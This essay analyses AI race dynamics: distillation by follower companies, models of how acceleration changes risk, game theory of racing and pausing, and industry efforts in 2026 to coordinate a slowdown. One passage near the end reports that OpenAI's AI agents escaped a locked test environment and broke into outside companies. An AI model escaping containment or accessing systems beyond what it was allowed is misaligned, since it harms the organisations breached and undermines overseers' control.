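The lag between two AI companies is a poor guide to how much later AI would come without the leader, because the follower builds on the leader's work. Similarly, a hiker who crosses deep snow in someone else's footprints might arrive ten minutes after them, but she would have arrived much later if she'd had to break the trail herself.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several ways followers benefit from leaders. They can hire the leaders' staff or work out a method from what its inventors have published. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Sometimes it helps followers just to know that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories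 produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. Leaders also read followers' papers and copy from them.

Followers also train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). They listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). They also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (quoted in CyberScoop).

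Those numbers measure how much text the companies took, not how far behind they would have been without it. In April, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation helps, and found patchy evidence that weakly suggested a company could match a stronger model with several times less computing power. DeepSeek had trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1, which scored 80 per cent on a mathematics competition. A smaller model that used almost as many parameters at once as R1 scored 73 per cent, and one that used about a twentieth as many scored 29 per cent.

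About 4 billion tokens can be enough for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Even so, Epoch AI doubted that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A follower also usually has to develop its model's reasoning through the model's own trial and error, which takes additional computing power.

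American companies have since made distillation harder, and the early results suggest that at least one follower depended on it. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it missed that date partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and Z.AI still released a smaller model that month, which it says performs like models about three times the size.

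Followers also depend on American chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that if the company entirely lost access to these chips abroad, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. The rule could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 into 2027. The forecast that Moonshot and Z.AI would match Mythos Preview in under nine months assumed that past trends would continue, so it may be out of date.

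If all the American leaders had stopped a few years ago, the followers would probably have needed much longer than the measured lag of four to ten months, because they would have had to make the discoveries themselves, without a stronger model to learn from. If a single company stopped, the delay could be longer or shorter than the measured lag. Its rivals would lose whatever they had been copying from it, but they could hire its researchers and rent its computers.

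### AI without a safety movement

The effect of a whole movement is even harder to estimate. Some people blame Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, for speeding up AI by interesting talented people in it. One writer responded by imagining a history in which Yudkowsky never talks to the founders of DeepMind or OpenAI, and neither those companies nor Anthropic exist. Language models still arrive, but quietly, as office software inside Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies, and nobody talks about general intelligence.

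In this story, developers don't train a model with as much computing power as GPT-3.5 until 2025, about three years later than in reality. They then notice that larger models make more money, and they catch up fast because chips have improved in the meantime. By 2028 the world has almost caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, but hardly anyone has worked on safety. The writer concludes that without the safety movement, AI development would have started more slowly and ended more explosively, and the world would have had no extra time to prepare.

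A commenter thought AI progress would have been only six months to a year behind by 2025. The commenter argued that the idea of thinking machines was already familiar from philosophy courses, science fiction and news of the computer Deep Blue beating the world chess champion, so many people would have tried whatever their computers allowed. The writer replied that Microsoft and Facebook might never have concentrated on language models, and pointed out that the world had neglected solar power for a couple of decades.

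They disagree about how many other people would have tried the same thing, and measurements of today's models can't settle that. The writer's conclusion also depends on how quickly the latecomers catch up. If better chips let them make up nearly three years by 2028, the safety movement has barely changed the arrival date of advanced AI. If they make up only half of that time, the movement has brought the date forward by about eighteen months. The writer admits the story is not evidence for either answer.

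## What is lost and gained when AI arrives sooner

Suppose the only effect of a company's work is that the same AI systems arrive in the same order, but earlier by some length of time, d. Whether this makes the world worse depends on the kind of harm, because some harms grow the longer people live with AI, while others shrink the longer people have had to prepare for it.

Take a steady harm, such as fraud by criminals who use AI to clone voices. If it costs an amount h in every year after AI arrives, an earlier arrival adds

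extra steady harm = h × d

If AI arrives a month sooner, AI-enabled fraud that costs $12 billion a year costs an extra $1 billion, unless the fraud also ends a month sooner. If banks need five years to catch up with the criminals whenever AI arrives, victims lose the same total but lose it earlier.

Transition risk works differently. The world incurs it once, in passing to a new technology, and its size depends on how well prepared the world is at that moment. The usual example is the risk of losing control of the first superintelligent system. If each year of preparation lowers this risk by r, then

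extra transition risk = r × d

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. If AI would end a state risk of s per year, an earlier arrival is a benefit:

state risk avoided = s × d

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which calls transition risk "step risk". The philosopher Toby Ord used the newer term "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

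All three quantities are proportional to d, so the dispute over whether ChatGPT brought AI forward by one week or by sixteen matters for the size of its release's net effect, but not for whether that effect was good or harmful. That depends on h, r and s.

### One month in numbers

To illustrate with invented assumptions about AI, suppose each year of preparation cuts the risk that AI causes human extinction by 1 percentage point. One month of acceleration then adds a twelfth of that, or about 0.083 points. In a population of 8.2 billion, that is about 6.8 million expected deaths.

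On the other side, Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If AI would halve these deaths, getting it a month sooner would save about 2.6 million lives. The earlier arrival would therefore cause more than twice as many deaths as it prevents.

The answer changes if preparation is less effective. Halving the world's deaths would save 31 million people a year, or 0.38 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. Acceleration therefore saves lives on balance only if a year of preparation would cut extinction risk by less than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that threshold falls to about 0.08 points.

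This count is crude because it gives the same weight to an 85-year-old who lives a few years longer as to a child who would otherwise have died with everyone else, and it leaves out people not yet born. Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have made more careful calculations that account for the length and quality of the lives at stake.

Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would use a different test for when to launch. As Bostrom summarises Binder's result, it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and similar dangers carry a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year makes a safe launch more than 0.1 per cent likelier. In this example, counting the lives that AI could save today weakens the case for waiting.

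### When faster progress lowers the risk

Some economists think that faster progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. (By an existential catastrophe they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.) Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly risk at that level. Cumulative risk, X, is then the risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels:

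X = ∫ δ(A) × (years spent per unit of A) dA

chance of survival = e^(−X)

In this model, technology never stops advancing, so the world has to pass through every level, including the dangerous ones. Faster progress reduces the risk because the world spends less time at each dangerous level, just as a lorry on a road under shellfire is safer if it drives faster.

If the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero fast enough, X, the sum of the risk over all years, is finite and acceleration lowers it. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain to happen at some point, and acceleration leaves its probability at 100 per cent. Faster progress can raise the risk for a few years by bringing a dangerous technology closer, but it can't raise the total. Stopping progress permanently would make a catastrophe certain, because the world would face the same risk every year indefinitely.

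Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to hope that the yearly risk will fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk then rises at first and falls later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Survival becomes possible if the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough with wealth, and if a society that spends all its new wealth on safety can reduce the danger. The planner who makes these choices in the model doesn't need to care much about the distant future.

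In one simulation, today's yearly risk is 0.1 per cent and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Skipping one month at today's risk would remove about 0.008 percentage points of cumulative risk, a tenth of what lost preparation added in the invented example above.

The result depends on assumptions that fit a single AI company badly. In the basic model, everything that affects the risk speeds up at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on technology, and accelerating technology can then reduce the chance of survival from above zero to zero. An AI company that brings forward more capable models does little to bring forward the laws and inspectors that might make them safe.

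The hopeful version also assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite other researchers who think current policy falls far short of this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the later fall in risk. It adds that people may never take precautions if AI systems' values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger.

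Above all, the basic model contains only state risk. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk, they make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ:

- If ζ = 1, each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and the total risk is the same at any speed.
- If ζ is greater than 1, introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them in turn, so faster progress raises the total.
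- If ζ is less than 1, faster progress lowers it.

Good policy can make faster development better on balance, partly because one precaution may cover many experiments. For instance, testing sewage for new germs protects a city against leaks from any of its laboratories. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the overall effect ambiguous, and nobody has measured ζ for AI.

A newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it also implies that progress can be too fast. We can't tell from the safest rate for technology in general whether AI is already moving faster than it should.

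### Whether the end of humanity moves too

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, wealth, culture and morals a year ahead of where they would have been. If life keeps getting better, every later generation gets a better life than it would have had. But humanity will end one day, and the overall value of the burst depends on whether that end also comes a year sooner.

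Suppose a year of human life is worth 10 today and will be worth 100 just before humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, perhaps because of an approaching asteroid, speeding up progress by a year skips a year worth 10 and adds one worth 100, for a gain of 90. If humanity instead destroys itself with some future invention, faster progress brings that invention forward too. People still skip the year worth 10, but no later year is added. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

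Ord doesn't say which ending is more likely. He complains that historians and economists who defend progress rarely ask, often because progress continues forever in their models. He is more open to speeding up only some kinds of progress, which he calls differential progress. But he warns its supporters that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, advancing the rest is probably even worse.

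Ord's argument also shows that faster progress can do harm even when it has "no effect" on the probability of catastrophe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If catastrophe is certain, faster progress can still bring it closer, and they acknowledge that this can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. The same is true of a single dangerous step. If building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction however long people wait, building it a month sooner shortens the lives of everyone alive by an average of three days. That loss is small compared with the benefit if AI would cure many diseases.

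How much is lost when a company speeds up AI therefore depends largely on whether preparation also happens sooner. If safety researchers can learn only from the newest models, then building those models sooner brings the research forward too, and r × d overstates the loss. If preparation consists of passing laws, training inspectors and letting the public make up its mind, it mostly goes at the same pace however fast AI advances, so acceleration leaves less time for it.

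### What people would do with the time

Amodei now wants AI companies to slow down, but he thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

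If Amodei is right, r was small in 2023 and is large now, so the same acceleration does more harm in 2026 than it did in 2023. A company that moved the whole schedule forward by three months in 2023 took away three months of researchers' time with much weaker models, but left them as much time with models like today's. Bringing critically dangerous models three months closer now takes away three of the most useful months.

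This verdict on 2023 is convenient for Amodei, whose company was developing frontier models at the time, and it covers only part of preparation. He also says that society needs time for public deliberation about how to use AI. That was true in 2023 too, and legislators can start drafting a law without a deceptive model to examine.

Nobody knows how much safety a month of research buys. The economist Li Gan has worked out what follows from different answers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, values a month's delay like this:

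value of a month's delay = (share of later danger that a month of safety research removes × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still for a month

Standing still is dangerous because existing models can do harm in the meantime. Gan takes the main numbers from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. In its worked example, AI needs 18 months at full speed to get from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control on the way.

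Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. On that assumption, a month's pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 per cent to about 72 per cent. Many people think the risk is much smaller. If it were 10 per cent and research were just as productive, the same formula would lower it by about 0.8 percentage points, still roughly ten times the figure in the one-month example.

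But Gan chose 8.3 per cent to match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation could lower the risk to 40 per cent, so the result is no more reliable than that guess. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down raises the risk, because people spend longer alongside dangerous models. In one of Gan's cases, limits on AI research extend the 18 months to 30 and raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

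Researchers also disagree about when extra time is worth most. The AI Futures Project wants most of it late, when the dangers are greatest and smarter AI can help with safety research. Bostrom likewise often favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In Gan's model, a year-long pause for safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, provided that early lessons keep their value. If half of those lessons become useless as AI improves, and research on later systems is three times as productive, the best pause begins in the tenth month. That pause leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for one at the start. Pausing at all therefore matters much more in this model than choosing the best time to do it.

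Even if alignment is very hard, a short delay could help. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks people can probably solve alignment, but not in three months, and probably not in time. One extra month won't save anyone if a solution needs ten more years of work and only two are available. But nobody knows how much work is left, so each month has some chance, though probably a small one, of making the difference.

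Extra time also helps only if companies use it for safety and not to train stronger models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that the government require frontier developers to devote perhaps 25 per cent of their computing power to safety research and publish the results. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from ordinary AI research, but a company has little reason to do ordinary research if it must share the results with its competitors.

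### Does delay store up computing power?

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would postpone the danger and make it worse. Chip factories would keep running while AI research stood still, they say, and developers could use all the new chips at once when the pause ended. AI would then advance faster than anyone could test it. The AI Futures Project shares this worry and calls unused computing power "dry tinder". It worries mainly about international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse, and less about a slowdown within the United States, which it expects to last about a year at most. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord adds that a moratorium could leave many developers "crowded just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts".

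If computing power doubles every six months, a developer that pauses for a year resumes with four times as much and could make up much of the lost time. By Gan's formula, a year's pause at the start of the 18 months would delay the final stage by only about five months.

Catching up isn't always dangerous, though. Gan finds that this early pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer waits while its models are still fairly harmless and then spends less time at the dangerous later stages. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the developer waits with a dangerous model already running. Both results assume that transition risk is proportional to speed, which is the case ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If ζ is greater than 1, the harm from the sprint after the pause could outweigh the pause's benefit.

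Developers also don't have to rush when a pause ends. With four times the computing power, a developer could follow its original schedule using an eighth of its chips instead of half, and devote much of the freed computing power to safety research. Whether it would do so depends on the rules that apply when the pause ends. It probably wouldn't if all restrictions ended at once and rivals were ready to move ahead.

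People sometimes use the stored-up computing argument to justify speeding AI up now, so that developers use chips as they become available and progress stays gradual. The argument could support an advance that makes better use of existing chips, but it is much weaker for a company such as Anthropic, whose hardware orders may add to the supply of chips that a later leap would use.

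## How one developer's choice changes what its rivals do

If Anthropic paused for a year, OpenAI might slow down because its closest competitor had fallen behind, or push harder because the lead was easier to win. So what would have happened if a company had not acted as it did depends partly on how its rivals would have reacted. Economists study such reactions with game theory, the analysis of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

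### A race that nobody wants to win

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model several companies competing to build AGI first. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of arriving first, while safety delays its arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every company whichever one causes it.

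When more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom, even if the industry's total resources haven't grown.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each company has 100 engineers, half working on speed and half on safety, and its chance of winning is proportional to the number working on speed. If there are two companies, one that moves ten engineers from safety to speed raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. If there are five, the same move raises it from 20 to about 23 per cent, so the gain is about a third smaller. But the ten engineers were making only their own company's AGI safer, which matters only if that company wins. With five companies it wins about a fifth of the time instead of half, so the expected loss of safety from moving them falls by more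 than half. Because the loss shrinks more than the gain, moving engineers to speed is more attractive with five companies than with two.

The model also has a critical market size. Below it, building AGI is worth more to a company on average than it costs. Above it, companies race even though success has a negative expected value. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if all goes well, doom costs each company 400, and the chance of doom is 25 per cent:

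- The winner expects 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400 = −25.
- A company that stays out while a rival wins expects −0.25 × 400 = −100.

All the companies would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a company that expects a rival to build it would rather take part and lose 25 than stay out and lose 100. As Dziuda puts it (UChicago Harris, 2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

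This could explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, without assuming that they are lying about the danger. It could also explain why they ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may want common rules not only out of public spirit but also because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This reasoning doesn't justify racing, because it doesn't count the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the companies.

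More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the market is below the critical size, because companies spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if the market is above that size. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only two or three companies were racing.

The model leaves out what companies do once they see each other's choices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the model's companies make one decision and never revise it. A real company can see a rival pause, pause too, and start again if the rival cheats. The model also has one finishing line, while AI companies sell a new product every few months and customers can switch.

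Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing at full speed is not stable, and the leader can do best by pausing until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can be stable.

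*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off, and even when the shared catastrophe is existential. The disagreement probably arises because companies in this model compete for a decisive strategic advantage, and a rival who can respond only after losing everything has little power to deter them.

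### How the prediction can make itself true

The intermediate case matters most for the replacement excuse. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose to pace (develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up) or race. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by making the same choice as B. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. If B paces, A gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing. The same is true for B. So if both expect a race, both race, and each can truthfully say that the other would have raced anyway. But each races only because it expects the other to. If both had expected restraint, both would have paced and ended up with twice as much.

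In this table, A should pace only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to pace. That threshold is harder to meet with more companies. Suppose A has two rivals, thinks each is 80 per cent likely to pace, and finds pacing worthwhile only if everyone does it. If the rivals choose independently, the chance that both pace is 64 per cent, just under the threshold, so A races.

Publicly predicting that rivals will build the technology can help make the prediction true. When the head of an AI company says that others will build it nearly as fast, rivals learn that the company doesn't expect them to hold back, and can infer that it probably won't hold back either.

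If the table's payoff for racing against a company that paces were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would do best by racing whatever the other did, though both would prefer pacing together (4 each) to racing together (2 each). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes this to be the industry's situation. Reassurance isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knew its rivals would pace would race to get ahead, so somebody has to enforce the agreement.

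At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) infer that each company would prefer to slow down if its rivals did the same.

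That preference fits both games, because in both everyone prefers a general slowdown to a general race. The games differ in whether a company would secretly keep going while its competitors stood still, a question few executives would answer honestly in public. The answer also depends on how dangerous the executives think AI is, so the essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* invites readers to enter their own probability of doom.

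### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a race between three equal companies. Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example, with its 18 months at full speed and 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A company in this model accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

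N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term contains N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all of them. The second term arises because a month's delay improves rivals' odds of winning the prize.

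With Gan's numbers, the first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so a racing company would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the risk by about 8.3 per cent. If one rule bound all three companies, none would lose ground by waiting, and they would accept any month's delay that lowered the risk by at least 0.25 per cent. They would choose a rule that extended the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk from 75 per cent to 6 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent instead, a common rule would cut it to about 4 per cent.

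Gan chose κ so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, as the worked example assumes. These figures therefore show how strong competition would have to be to explain a race at that speed, not how strong it really is.

Suppose only one company slows to the pace of the common rule. Its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves.

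Most of this improvement comes from the careful company no longer adding its third of the danger, rather than from its rivals' reaction. If the rivals had carried on exactly as before, the same equations would give a risk of about 61 per cent. This assumes that each company's development is a separate source of danger, which suits accidents during training, since they could happen at any company. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, the danger depends only on how far the leader has got, so a company that stops alone lowers the risk only if its absence slows the leader.

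Rivals might also speed up. When a competitor drops back, a company has a better chance of winning, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But each extra month of lead now improves its odds by more, which gives it a reason to go faster. In Gan's model with N companies, a little restraint by one slows its rivals only if the winner's prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what each company would be worth without the prize. With three companies, the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and with six, more than 24 times. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. In their model, when a company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too.

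Gan also finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign rivals, which the model ignores. A company that published alone would give its competitors an improvement while they kept their own discoveries secret.

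### The race to the top

Amodei's Race to the Top would work in the opposite direction from these contests. Amodei describes it as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, since recruits, customers and journalists may all favour a company that has them. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised. He says the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

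*Competitively irresponsible* (2025) casts doubt on whether a careful company can stay more careful than its competitors. In its model, players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it against each other. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but weaken the technology in the contest. In every equilibrium where the players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restrictions, even if some care much more about the risk than others. However, the model doesn't include recruits or customers who reward caution, and Amodei's argument depends on them.

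His main evidence is what he says happens when recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead the other company about how much recruits care. A misled company might still adopt a good practice, but it would probably drop it after learning the truth.

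The spread of safety frameworks like Anthropic's is better evidence, though other companies might have written them anyway. The events of 2026 have the same weakness as evidence. Amodei called for slower development in a September essay, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But Altman had another reason to do so. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its training. Soon afterward, and well before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman was saying that developers might have to pace AI.

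The evidence of downward pressure on safety standards is more direct. Anthropic, the company that most wanted to raise its rivals' standards, dropped its unconditional promise to pause and gave its competitors' likely behaviour as a reason.

The two effects may well apply to different practices. Writing a safety framework or publishing a technique barely slows a company and can attract staff, so these practices can spread through imitation. Pausing slows a company a great deal, and Amodei gives no example of a rival slowing down because Anthropic did. He says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, which shows that it is willing to make such sacrifices but not that any other company has followed its example.

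Some of the practices that spread easily are also less useful during a race, because competition makes it harder for a developer to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research consists of evaluating risk, which is useful mainly if a developer can hold back when the results are bad.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several safety policies now compare a model's risk with what competitors have already released. They consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If criminals can get the same help from a rival model without safeguards, strict safeguards on one more model may stop few crimes while turning away many honest users.

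In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

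If every company followed the last condition, they could not weaken their safeguards step by step in response to each other, because each would have to stay safer than the company it was reacting to. But if a single developer without such a rule released a badly protected model, all the others could relax their safeguards to just above its level.

Anthropic's change of February 2026 concerns whether to keep developing at all. Its stated reason is that if a careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This combines two claims. The first is that the others would go on regardless. Gan's figures suggest that even then, stopping alone could help a good deal, provided that each company's work is a separate source of danger. The second is that a company that stops can no longer do useful safety research. Gan's model can't test this, because every company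 in it keeps doing safety research at the same rate however slowly it builds.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies only while it has a significant lead, so it does not cover the situation in the payoff table, where several companies are level and each would slow down if the others did. A promise to slow down if named competitors also do would cover that situation, though somebody would have to check that the competitors had slowed down.

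The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a developer skip some checks, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must generally have been through the full risk assessment or have been on sale before the code was published, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. A careless competitor's latest release would not normally qualify, so it can't lower the standard for everyone else.

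The difference between "no riskier" and "only a little riskier" matters because small additions build up. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1 per cent, and each developer may release any model that raises the current level by no more than a tenth. The first release at that limit takes the risk to 1.1 per cent and the second to 1.21. If six companies each release two such models a year, the risk is about 3.1 per cent after one year and nearly 10 per cent after two, even though all 24 releases obeyed the rule. Each release also increases the amount of risk the next may add, because the limit is a tenth of the current level.

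A limit on the total risk would prevent this. If the limit were 2 per cent, the eighth release would break it. Its developer could fairly complain that its model added little more risk than the seventh, which was allowed. Fishing fleets have the same problem when each boat's catch is small but the stock is collapsing, and governments usually deal with it by giving each boat a quota. No company can set quotas for its competitors, so the limit needs a government or an agreement.

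### Attempts to slow everyone together

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading developers find a coordinated way to pause. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, the company argued that without a global mechanism, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. Companies would also need to verify that their rivals had stopped. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued in a report that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules.

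The two companies were closer by late July, when employees across the industry published a joint petition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. It requests the means to slow down, which don't yet exist, rather than a slowdown now. The signatories write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own.

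Signatures rose from 1,171 in one version of the letter to the 1,324 that Willison reports. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the result.

John Schulman, now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In the payoff table, such common knowledge can be enough to move both companies from racing to pacing, because only doubt about each other holds them back. It would have much less effect in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

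Amodei set out a plan in September with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

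Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require it of others. The step does not slow AI development by itself, but Amodei describes it as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down.

Anthropic has begun to carry it out. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announces that the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions.

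A developer can, however, withhold evidence that might help its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, because developers who are behind learn a lot from those ahead, but the redactions mean that competitors and the public have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

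The second step has produced audits but no limit on speed. On 29 September Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers as internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster. But if it led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk in the model would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the companies would also put more into capability research.

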